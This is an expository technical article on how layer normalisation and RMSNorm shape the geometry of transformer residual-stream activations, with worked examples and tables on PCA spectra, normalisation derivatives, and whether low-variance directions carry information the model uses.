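# Layer normalisation and the geometry of residual-stream activations: do low-variance directions carry useful information?

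## Hidden states, normalisation and four meanings of a small direction

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. This vector is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Each layer changes the vector a little, and the model predicts the next token from its final value. Normalisation layers rescale the vector before each part of the network uses it.

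Over many tokens, these vectors spread out very unevenly. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance partway through GPT-2. Tokens' vectors differ little along the other 766. The question is whether those directions carry information that the model uses, particularly about how uncertain its predictions are. This is hard to answer partly because "small" and "useful" each have several meanings, and people often quote a result about one meaning as if it were about another.

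### The residual stream

The network is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Neither of them replaces the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it. If e is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start, then after L blocks the vector is

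h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L,

where a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block k. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state.

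Interpretability researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, and "writes" when it adds its output. Both operations are linear, so individual coordinates have no special status in principle. If we ignore normalisation, rotating the hidden states together with every matrix that touches them leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore discuss directions, meaning unit vectors at any angle, more than coordinates. Trained models do, however, put very large values in a few particular coordinates.

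The residual stream has limited room for the results of earlier layers. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis (defined below) on the matrices at the two ends of the network, and found that in wide models these mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. Layers can use the rest to pass information to one another. It is therefore plausible that directions with little weight at the output are heavily used in the middle layers, but the analysis examined weight matrices and did not measure what the hidden states contain.

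### Where normalisation sits

In most current models a layer F updates the stream by

h ← h + F(Norm(h)).

F receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself stays unnormalised. This is the "pre-norm" arrangement, which *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) calls the modern standard. The original transformer used "post-norm", h ← Norm(h + F(h)), which normalises the stream at every step. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 open-weight models, 12 of which normalise only the input of each layer. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalise both input and output. The two OLMo 2 models normalise only the output, before adding it to the stream.

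A pre-norm model needs one more normalisation at the end, as the side-by-side formulas in *KiteNorm* (2026) show, because nothing has yet rescaled the stream itself. After it comes the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · Norm(h).

The logits are raw scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. In GPT-2 this last matrix takes 768 numbers to 50,257.

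Norm is usually one of two functions. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β.

Here m(x) is the mean of the d coordinates and Var(x) their variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the shift β are vectors that the model learns in training. RMSNorm is simpler:

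RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed RMSNorm, which omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction to save computation. When the coordinates of x already average zero, the two methods give the same result except for the shift that LayerNorm adds. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) identifies when centring the weights of the preceding linear layer guarantees that zero mean, so that an engineer can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing any prediction.

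LayerNorm computes Var(x) over the coordinates of a single vector, whereas the variance in "low-variance direction" is measured across many tokens. The two are not directly related, but dividing by √Var(x) affects how much a move along each direction changes LayerNorm's output.

Some recent models don't have a single residual stream. DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel streams with learned mixing between them (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*), and Tencent's Hy4 also has four (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*). In another design, the attention residual, each layer takes in a weighted average of all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs, instead of the plain sum used in an ordinary transformer (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Anyone making a claim about "the" hidden state of such a model has to specify which vector they mean.

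### Variance, principal components and singular values

Take N hidden states h₁, …, h_N from one layer, over some stated set of tokens, and let μ be their mean. The variance along a unit vector v is the average of (v·(h_i − μ))². The covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ

contains the variances along all directions at once, because the variance along v equals vᵀCv. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The first principal component has the largest variance of any direction. The second has the largest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on down. Finding them is principal component analysis, or PCA.

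Suppose there are two dimensions and four tokens, with hidden states (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The mean is zero. The variance is 5 along each coordinate and the covariance between them is 3, so

C = [5 3; 3 5].

Each coordinate has variance 5, but the principal components are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 8, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 2. The first accounts for 80% of the total variance, and the second is the low-variance direction.

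The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … (the right singular vectors), and W maps v_k to a vector of length σ_k, the k-th singular value. If the rows of W are the four centred hidden states, the right singular vectors are the two principal components again, with singular values √32 ≈ 5.66 and √8 ≈ 2.83. In general, for N centred hidden states, σ_k² is N times the variance along v_k. The SVD of a weight matrix involves no tokens. A small singular value then means that the matrix's output changes little when its input moves along that direction, however much the hidden states vary along it.

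The first principal component's share of the variance can depend heavily on which tokens are included. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B this share is 97%, but falls to 3% when they exclude the first token of each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is 99.7% even after the same exclusion.

Many interpretability tools keep the top of this ranking and discard the rest. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) looks for the direction that separates two languages, but only among the top 150 principal components. The toolkit in *EasySteer* (2025) can take the direction of greatest variance among contrasting examples and add it to hidden states to change the model's behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to vectors for several hundred personas and finds that 4 to 19 components explain 70% of the variation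 among them. These methods are sensible when the researcher wants the largest contrast between groups, but they can miss a feature of interest that varies little.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds hidden states from a small number of learned directions. Researchers usually judge it by the share of variance it explains, which can hide large errors in the low-variance directions. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or roughly 890 for Qwen. How much this matters depends on what information the low-variance directions carry.

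### Four things "small" can mean

The commonest meaning is low variance across tokens, as above.

A second meaning is low energy, where energy is the average of (v·h)² without subtracting the mean first. It equals the variance plus (v·μ)², so a large constant offset adds energy but no variance. Adding (10, −10) to all four hidden states in the example leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, and the variance along (1, −1)/√2 is still 2. But the energy along that direction is now 202, against 8 along the other component, so the ranking is reversed. Centring the data before running an SVD can therefore change which direction a paper describes as small.

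In the third meaning, a direction is small if a weight matrix that reads the stream, usually the unembedding, has a small singular value along it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding fall sharply to near zero at around the 755th of 768. There is a separate literature of experiments on this "dark subspace". But every attention head and MLP reads the stream through its own matrices, each with its own weak directions. For example, each reading matrix of a 64-dimensional head ignores at least 704 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. A direction that the unembedding barely reads may therefore still be read strongly by other parts of the model.

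The last meaning is low sensitivity, where moving the hidden state along the direction changes the model's final output very little. This counts effects through every route to the output, including later layers and the final normalisation. Adding a vector that the unembedding maps to nearly zero can still make the hidden state larger, and the final normalisation then divides by that larger size and shrinks every logit.

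Salfati combines two of the four meanings in a formula, importance = variance × sensitivity. For an output y = g·h that depends linearly on the hidden state h, the variance of y is the sum over principal components of λ_k (g·v_k)², where λ_k is the variance along component v_k. Each component therefore contributes its variance times the *square* of the output's sensitivity to it, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance of another contributes equally if the output is ten times as sensitive to it. Salfati also added small random noise along each principal component in GPT-2, found roughly uniform sensitivity when averaged over tokens, and concluded that importance must be spread broadly. This conclusion doesn't follow, because with uniform sensitivity the product is as uneven as the variance. If small directions do matter in GPT-2, the reason must be one that this averaged measurement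 does not capture.

A toy model shows that a direction can be small in one of the four senses but not in another. A hidden state has four coordinates, A to D, which vary independently, and one layer remains before the unembedding. That layer sets A to zero by subtracting its value, and adds ten times D to C. The unembedding then multiplies A, B, C and D by 2, 0.01, 1 and 0.02 respectively to give four logits. The scale of the normalisation is held fixed.

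| Direction | Mean | Variance | Energy | Singular value of the unembedding | Sensitivity of the logits | Typical effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.09 | 2,500.09 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 10 | about 1 |

The last column is the standard deviation times the sensitivity. B ranks first by PCA but hardly changes the logits. A ranks first by both energy and the unembedding's singular values, but the last layer erases it completely. D ranks last or next to last on all three measures, although it has ten times B's effect with a ten-thousandth of the variance.

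The numbers are invented, but the mechanisms are not unusual. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean that these neurons delete the information they read. Layers also routinely move information from one direction to another.

### Three senses of "useful"

Information is decodable if a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to recover it from the hidden state. Decodability does not imply that the model uses the information. In a related experiment on Mistral 7B, Salfati applied the model's own output head to the hidden state halfway through the network. That head picked the same next token as the full model 5.5% of the time, compared with 30.2% for a head trained for that layer. The middle of the network therefore holds a good deal of information about the prediction in a form that the final head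 cannot read. The trained head's result does not show whether the later blocks use that information.

Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by deleting or altering the hidden state's component along it and seeing whether the output changes. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with top components. In one case study, removing the first principal component at the 12th layer made the model give its answer without the usual response format. However, interventions can push hidden states to values that never occur in ordinary text. A large change along a direction may therefore affect the output even if the small natural variation along it never does.

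The most demanding sense is that a direction adds information not available elsewhere. For uncertainty, the obvious alternative source is the model's own output, because the probability of its top token already measures confidence and takes no extra computation to obtain. A probe on low-variance directions might therefore predict the model's mistakes quite well without adding any information. Testing for this means comparing predictors on the same data, all using the output probabilities and high-variance components, with and without the low-variance directions.

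## What normalisation does to the scale of each direction

The layers and unembedding matrix of a pre-norm model receive only normalised hidden states, so how much a small direction matters depends on what normalisation does to it. Normalisation fixes the length of each token's vector but leaves the proportions inside the vector largely unchanged, so small directions stay small relative to large ones.

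### Projection, sphere and ellipsoid

Let **1** be the d-dimensional vector whose coordinates all equal one, and let P = I − **1** **1**ᵀ/d. Multiplying a vector x by P subtracts the mean of its coordinates, which removes its component along **1**. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) uses this to split LayerNorm into a projection and a scaling. The projected vector Px lies in the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Its squared length is d · Var(x), so dividing by the standard deviation gives it a length of √d. Every token's vector therefore lies on the same sphere, with a radius of about 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2 and 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

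LayerNorm therefore gives the same output for x and for ax + b**1**, for any number b and any positive a, as Pakniyat proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (2026). The output depends only on the direction of Px. The constant ε makes this slightly inexact, because it puts each point slightly inside the sphere. With the usual ε of 0.00001, this effect is negligible unless the variance of the coordinates is tiny.

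The gain γ then stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, and the shift β moves its centre. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, give the equation (z − β)ᵀ Γ⁻² (z − β) = d for the output z, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The outputs do not cover the whole ellipsoid, because the sphere lay in a hyperplane and the gain only tilts that hyperplane. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that if no gain is zero, the outputs (with β subtracted) are all perpendicular to the vector with coordinates 1/γ_i, because the gains cancel in the dot product and leave the sum of the normalised coordinates, which is zero. A PCA of LayerNorm's outputs will therefore always find one direction with no variance, whatever the model has learned.

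The gain has one number per coordinate, so it can rescale activations only along the coordinate axes. A principal component usually mixes many coordinates, so amplifying one component relative to another generally requires the weight matrix that comes next.

RMSNorm skips the projection. Its outputs before the gain lie on a sphere of radius √d in the full space.

### Which small changes survive

The derivative of LayerNorm shows how it transforms a small change δ in the hidden state x. Let σ = √(‖Px‖²/d + ε), and let ŷ = Px/σ be the normalised vector before the gain.

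1. The projected vector Px changes by Pδ.
2. The quantity σ² changes by 2(Px·δ)/d. Dividing by 2σ gives the change in σ, which is (ŷ·δ)/d.
3. By the quotient rule, ŷ changes by Pδ/σ − Px(ŷ·δ)/(dσ²), which equals (1/σ)(P − ŷŷᵀ/d)δ.

Multiplying by the gain gives the full derivative,

J = (1/σ) diag(γ) (P − ŷŷᵀ/d).

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives this matrix and the size of its effect in each direction. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for RMSNorm, without the centring step. The table shows the factor that each method applies before the gain, where r is the root-mean-square size of x, including ε.

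| Direction of the small change | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Along **1** | 0 | no special treatment |
| Along the hidden state itself (centred, for LayerNorm) | ε/σ³ | ε/r³ |
| Perpendicular to both | 1/σ | 1/r |

When σ is 1 and ε is 0.00001, a change along the hidden state shrinks by a factor of 100,000. LayerNorm thus passes on changes in d − 2 directions and divides them all by the same number. Hidden states generally grow with depth, so a change of fixed size has a smaller effect on LayerNorm's output in later layers.

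Most directions lie somewhere between parallel and perpendicular to the hidden state. Suppose a unit vector v accounts for a share s of the hidden state's squared length. Under RMSNorm, a small change along v moves the normalised vector by √(1 − s)/r per unit of change, where r is the hidden state's root mean square. This factor is 0.1/r when s is 99% and almost 1/r when s is close to zero. The normalised vector is therefore least sensitive to changes along directions in which the hidden state is already large.

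Normalisation favours small directions, but only slightly compared with how widely the variances differ. In Salfati's GPT-2 measurement, two directions shared 90% of the variance, so their standard deviation was nearly 60 times that of a typical remaining direction. With s at 45% for each, the formula lowers the sensitivity along these two directions by only about a quarter.

### The all-ones direction

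LayerNorm completely removes each hidden state's component along the all-ones vector **1**, a direction with no obvious connection to language. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) checked whether hidden states have any such component to begin with. They passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each hidden state and **1** before and after normalisation. In every model except GPT-2 XL, including the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm, the angle before normalisation already averaged about 90°, with very little spread.

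They also trained GPT-2-style models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. The angle averaged 90° at every checkpoint under both methods. It also averaged 90° between two randomly chosen vectors, so **1** looks like any other direction. This is expected in a high-dimensional space, since the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from 90° by about one degree.

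Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. The angles alone don't establish this for RMSNorm models, because they show only that the component along **1** is small. Layers in an RMSNorm model, unlike those in a LayerNorm model, can still read that component, and only deleting it would show whether they do. The paper's better argument is that Llama models perform very well without the subtraction.

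Brody and colleagues found that LayerNorm's projection can speed up training. They trained a one-layer transformer with eight dimensions to name the most common token in a sequence, which it can do by attending equally to every token. Each token has a key, and its attention score is the dot product of that key with a query. The projection makes all keys perpendicular to **1**, so a query that points along **1** gives them all the same score. The trained model aligned its queries this way. A version without the projection also reached the solution, but needed three times as many training steps. The paper reports that such effects are much less evident in larger models. The projection removes one dimension whatever the model's size, which is a much smaller share of the space when there are 4,096 dimensions instead of eight.

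*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) measures the effect of normalisation differently, by estimating the local learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameters effectively matter, for the layer that follows. When the inputs have no component along **1**, one weight per output is redundant, and in theory the coefficient should fall by one half for each redundant weight. The estimates for LayerNorm match this prediction except with ten outputs, where the estimator failed. For RMSNorm the drop is about zero.

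Scaling also affects which keys attention can select. A key inside the convex hull of the other keys can never receive the highest attention score. Scaling prevents this by placing the keys on a sphere, where no point lies inside the convex hull of the others. In a four-layer language model with eight dimensions, Brody and colleagues found that 32% to 51% of keys in each layer could not receive the highest score without scaling, and that scaling reduced this to zero.

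In principle, attention can therefore still select a token that differs from the others only along a small direction. But the guarantee assumes that a query can point anywhere in the space. Each head in the smallest GPT-2 uses only 64 of 768 dimensions, and keys can fall inside the region again after projection. Later theoretical papers have mostly built on the result. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) credits it with showing that LayerNorm makes attention more expressive, and separately examines whether LayerNorm stops tokens' vectors from becoming alike in deep networks.

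### One divisor for all directions

Whitening would equalise the variances. It estimates the covariance matrix from many tokens and divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1. LayerNorm and RMSNorm instead divide all coordinates of a token by one number r, computed from that token alone. Ignoring the gain, RMSNorm therefore preserves the ratio of u·x to v·x for any two directions u and v. If r were the same for every token, the covariance matrix would be divided by r², and the ratios between variances would not change.

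Batch normalisation, an older method, is closer to whitening than LayerNorm is. It divides each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation over many examples, but it does not equalise the variance of directions that mix coordinates. Gupta and colleagues point out that its learned gain and shift can undo this division if the original scale was useful. LayerNorm's gain and shift cannot undo its division, because the divisor changes from token to token while the gain stays fixed.

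Real tokens differ in length, so normalisation can change the spectrum by reweighting them. Suppose that one of 1,000 tokens has length 1,000 and the rest have length 10. The long token contributes 91% of the total squared length before RMSNorm and 0.1% after it. So a first principal component that gets its share of the variance from one very long token, like the one Delisle and Tan found in Llama-3.1-8B, may dominate the residual stream but be a minor part of the layers' input.

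A four-dimensional example under RMSNorm, with a gain of 1 and ε ignored, shows what the common divisor does within a token.

| Hidden state | r | Large coordinate after RMSNorm | Small coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | 2.550 | 1.961 | 0.392 |
| (20, 1, 0, 0) | 10.012 | 1.998 | 0.100 |

The small coordinate is 1 in both hidden states, but its normalised values differ by a factor of nearly four because the large coordinate sets the scale. The large coordinate quadruples, but its normalised value barely changes because it is already close to the maximum of √4 = 2.

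RMSNorm also reverses the ranking by variance. Across these two tokens, the small coordinate has no variance in the residual stream, but after RMSNorm it has about 65 times as much variance as the large one. A probe that reads the normalised small coordinate could tell the two tokens apart perfectly, even though the information came from the large coordinate. Anyone who reports that a low-variance direction predicts something should therefore say whether they took the hidden states before or after normalisation, and check whether the length of the hidden state predicts the same thing equally well.

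The example also qualifies a claim in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that attention and MLP layers cannot detect the norm of the residual stream. They cannot detect a rescaling of the whole vector, but if some direction has a known constant value on every token, r can be recovered from its normalised value. The paper considers whether this insensitivity to the norm explains why layers partly reverse the previous layer's update, and concludes that it is not the main cause, because the reversal also occurs in models that place normalisation differently.

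Small directions, in turn, have little effect on the scale that normalisation applies. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the current hidden state, the state's squared length grows by the square of the vector's length. To make the state 10% longer, the added vector must be 46% as long as the state itself. Entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, can achieve the same effect with a smaller vector only if the state already has a large component in the direction they write to.

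Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that trained models use large coordinates mainly to increase the normalisation divisor. In several large language models they found a few fixed coordinates with very high values on almost all tokens. In one of their own models, the learned gain was close to 1 for most coordinates but as low as 0.004 for the large one, coordinate 304. The large value thus contributes fully to the divisor, and the gain then removes most of it before the next matrix multiplication.

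Their training experiments support this, mostly on models with 2 billion parameters:

- Capping activations at 100 or below made training diverge in the standard model, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006.
- Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss by 0.259.
- In models with gated attention, adding a learned gate after that replacement function cut the gap to the equivalent RMSNorm model from 0.084 to 0.018.

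The replacement also required a much lower learning rate, so the figure of 0.259 doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling. The gate result is more informative because the gate restores a way to control scale without restoring the divisor. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why models need this rescaling. A large coordinate with nearly the same value on every token may keep r steady, so that fluctuations in other directions would have less effect on small ones.

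The common divisor can also make it harder to tell which coordinates matter. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) studies a vision-language model and compares the coordinates involved in writing out an object's position with those involved in repairing the effects of a corrupted image. To test whether the final RMSNorm had created the difference between them, it used the transpose of its derivative to map directions back to the stream before normalisation, and found that the difference was already present there. The test only compared rankings and did not intervene on the unnormalised state.

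### Interference between subspaces

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, generalise the two-coordinate example. An attention head often needs only one kind of information, such as a token's position. Suppose the hidden state is a sum x = x_pos + x_type + x_prev, for the token's position, its type and the type of the previous token. Without normalisation, a suitable matrix can extract x_pos alone. With normalisation in front of it, the same matrix returns

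x_pos / ‖x_pos + x_type + x_prev‖,

up to a constant. The head now receives position information whose strength depends on the other two.

This dependence disappears only if the total length is the same for every combination of position, type and previous type. Menary and colleagues prove that each part must then have a constant length and be perpendicular to the others. Each part therefore lies on a sphere within its subspace, which costs the model one degree of freedom per subspace. Normalising after the query, key and value matrices avoids this requirement.

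The theorem concerns perfect independence, and the size of the violation depends heavily on which subspace varies. If a subspace holds 1% of the squared length and its contribution doubles, everything else shrinks by about 0.5%. If it holds 90%, everything else shrinks by 27%. Large directions can therefore disturb the reading of small ones far more than the reverse. But the disturbance multiplies all small components by the same positive number, so it affects a reader that uses their absolute sizes but not one that uses only their signs or ratios.

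Menary and colleagues tested a small transformer they had trained on addition. With normalisation before attention, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. The spread was much wider with normalisation after the matrices, as the theory predicts, although the contrast was weaker in one of the model variations. They then added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and messages. Noise of 1% in all layers at once lowered accuracy by 10% or more. Heads that focused almost entirely on one token were less sensitive to noise, and only 1% of them switched to a different token when the noise was 11%.

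The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues say they did not observe interference between real subspaces. Removing the constraint did not help either. The model with normalisation after the matrices was about as accurate as the usual design on familiar problems (91.0% against 91.4%) but less accurate on more complex ones (46.8% against 66.7%). So interference is a mathematical consequence of the usual design, but nobody has yet shown that it does much harm in a trained model.

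### Why the relative variances are not arbitrary

Without normalisation, one could multiply every hidden state by any invertible matrix A and leave the network's function unchanged. To do this, one would multiply the embeddings and each layer's output weights by A, and every matrix that reads the hidden states by A⁻¹. The covariance matrix of the hidden states would change from C to ACAᵀ, and a suitable A could give it any positive eigenvalues, including equal ones. Whether a direction had low variance would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

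RMSNorm removes most of this freedom. Suppose we double the second coordinate of the earlier hidden state (5, 1, 0, 0) and halve the weights that read it. Without normalisation, the output stays the same. With RMSNorm, r rises from 2.550 to 2.693, so every reader receives about 5% less than before. For (20, 1, 0, 0) the loss is only 0.4%, so no fixed adjustment of the weights can compensate for both tokens. To keep the function the same, A must multiply the length of every hidden state by the same factor, which leaves only rotations (including reflections) and an overall rescaling. These can rotate or reflect the principal components and multiply all the eigenvalues by one number, but they preserve the ratios between the eigenvalues.

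The argument requires folding the gain into the next weight matrix by replacing W with W diag(γ). *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are not folded in and differ between coordinates, the only rotations that work are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. *ARO* (2026) notes that after folding, any rotation works if the embeddings, all layers and the output head share it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the same holds for LayerNorm once the centring has also been moved into neighbouring layers. With LayerNorm, the component along **1** can also have any variance without affecting the output, because no layer uses it.

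Sweeney tested the permitted changes numerically. Random reorderings, with sign flips where the theory allows them, changed the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2 changed its outputs by 105.8, because sign flips alter the mean that LayerNorm subtracts.

The ratio between the variances of two directions is therefore a real property of a trained RMSNorm model. It measures how much one direction contributes to the differences between tokens compared with the other, and rescaling one relative to the other would change the function the model computes. The next matrix can still give a low-variance direction a large weight, so the ratio does not show how much the model uses each direction. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages this but does not prevent it.

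The constraint is also much looser for small directions than for large ones. If a direction holds 0.01% of a hidden state's squared length, stretching it tenfold and dividing the weights that read it by ten changes r by only 0.5%. The variance along that direction would rise 100-fold, but the model would behave almost exactly as before. The gap between the few largest directions and the rest is therefore well determined, but the order among the small directions means much less.

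Even the large ratios depend on the architecture. Qiu and colleagues inserted a learned vector λ before the normalisation, so that layers compute RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x). The scale of each coordinate can then vary freely again, because shrinking a coordinate in the stream can be offset by enlarging its entry in λ. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way, its largest activation was 640 instead of 2,800, and its loss was 0.003 lower. One entry of λ had grown to 7.19, while the ordinary gain for the same coordinate was 0.06.

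## How variance is spread in trained models

The variance of the residual stream can appear to lie almost entirely along one direction or to be spread over thousands, depending on the model, the layer and the choice of tokens. The most extreme concentration often comes from a few tokens whose hidden states have extremely large norms, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary tokens differ.

### Counting dimensions

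Papers usually summarise a spectrum (the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in descending order) in one number. The simplest is the number of principal components needed to reach some share of the total variance, often 90%. Two other measures use each component's share, p_k = λ_k / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …):

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

spectral entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If D directions have equal variance, the participation ratio is D and the entropy is ln D. If one direction has all the variance, the participation ratio is 1 and the entropy is 0. Raising e to the power of the entropy therefore also gives a number of directions.

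For the eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The participation ratio is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.38. The table adds two more lopsided spectra.

| Eigenvalues | Components for 90% | Participation ratio | Spectral entropy | e to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 2.97 |
| 90, 10 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 90, then 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 2.76 |

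In the last two rows, one direction holds 90% of the variance. The other 10% lies along a single direction in one row and along a thousand in the other, but the first two measures are almost the same in both. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, explain that squaring the shares suppresses small eigenvalues, while the logarithm in the entropy gives them more weight. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the low-variance directions from a participation ratio near 1.

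### Layers and model families

An early survey, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), ran about 10,000 text sequences through GPT-2 Small and found that the spectrum of the model's residual stream roughly follows a power law. A power law has no natural boundary between high-variance and low-variance directions, so researchers have to choose where to put any cut-off.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared 16 models using the residual-stream vectors of nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences. The table gives the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance in some of these models.

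| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models, variance collapses to one component in the middle layers, and in most of them it spreads out again by the last layer. In the other three models it never collapses. Li and Subramani link the collapse to extreme values in single coordinates, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

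The families probably differ less than this suggests. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's hidden state in Llama 3 8B is at least a hundred times as long as the others, so Li and Subramani's sample apparently left that token out. Llama's tokeniser puts a special start token before each text, and a start token is never a noun or a verb. The tokenisers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not add one by default, so the extreme hidden state falls on the first word of a sentence, which can enter the PCA. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that the first component dominates Llama-3.1-8B only when the first token is included. But it can't fully explain the result for Qwen, where the first component still dominated after the first token was excluded.

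Even in the collapsed models, the remaining variance contains linguistic information. A linear probe choosing among eight grammatical categories correctly identified 97% of plural nouns, averaged over the layers of GPT-2 Small. The dominant component mainly separates first words from later ones, so it could hardly support that accuracy on its own.

### One long token among ten thousand

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single long token forces a large singular value. Stack the hidden states x₀, x₁, … as the rows of a matrix. Its largest squared singular value σ₁² is the largest possible value of Σ(x_i·v)² over unit vectors v. Choosing v along x₀ shows that

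σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where M is the squared length of x₀, R is the total squared length of the other tokens, and α is the average of cos² of their angles to x₀, weighted by squared length. If M is much larger than R, one direction holds nearly everything, even if no other token points that way.

The same thing happens in PCA, which subtracts the mean first. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden states in 1,000 dimensions. All but one come from ordinary tokens and have a variance of 1 in every direction, so their typical length is about 32. The remaining state points along a unit vector u and is k times as long. It adds about k²/10 to the variance along u and nothing to the variance in the 999 directions orthogonal to u.

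| Length of the extreme token (k) | Variance along u | Share of the first component | Participation ratio | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1% | 911 | about 900 |
| 100 | 1,001 | 50% | 4 | about 800 |
| 1,000 | about 100,000 | 99% | 1.02 | 1 |

Among the 9,999 ordinary tokens, u carries 0.1% of the variance, about the same as any other direction. Deleting the one remaining token from the data brings the participation ratio back to about 1,000. The middle row also shows that the summary measures can disagree widely, since they give 4 and 800 "dimensions" for the same data.

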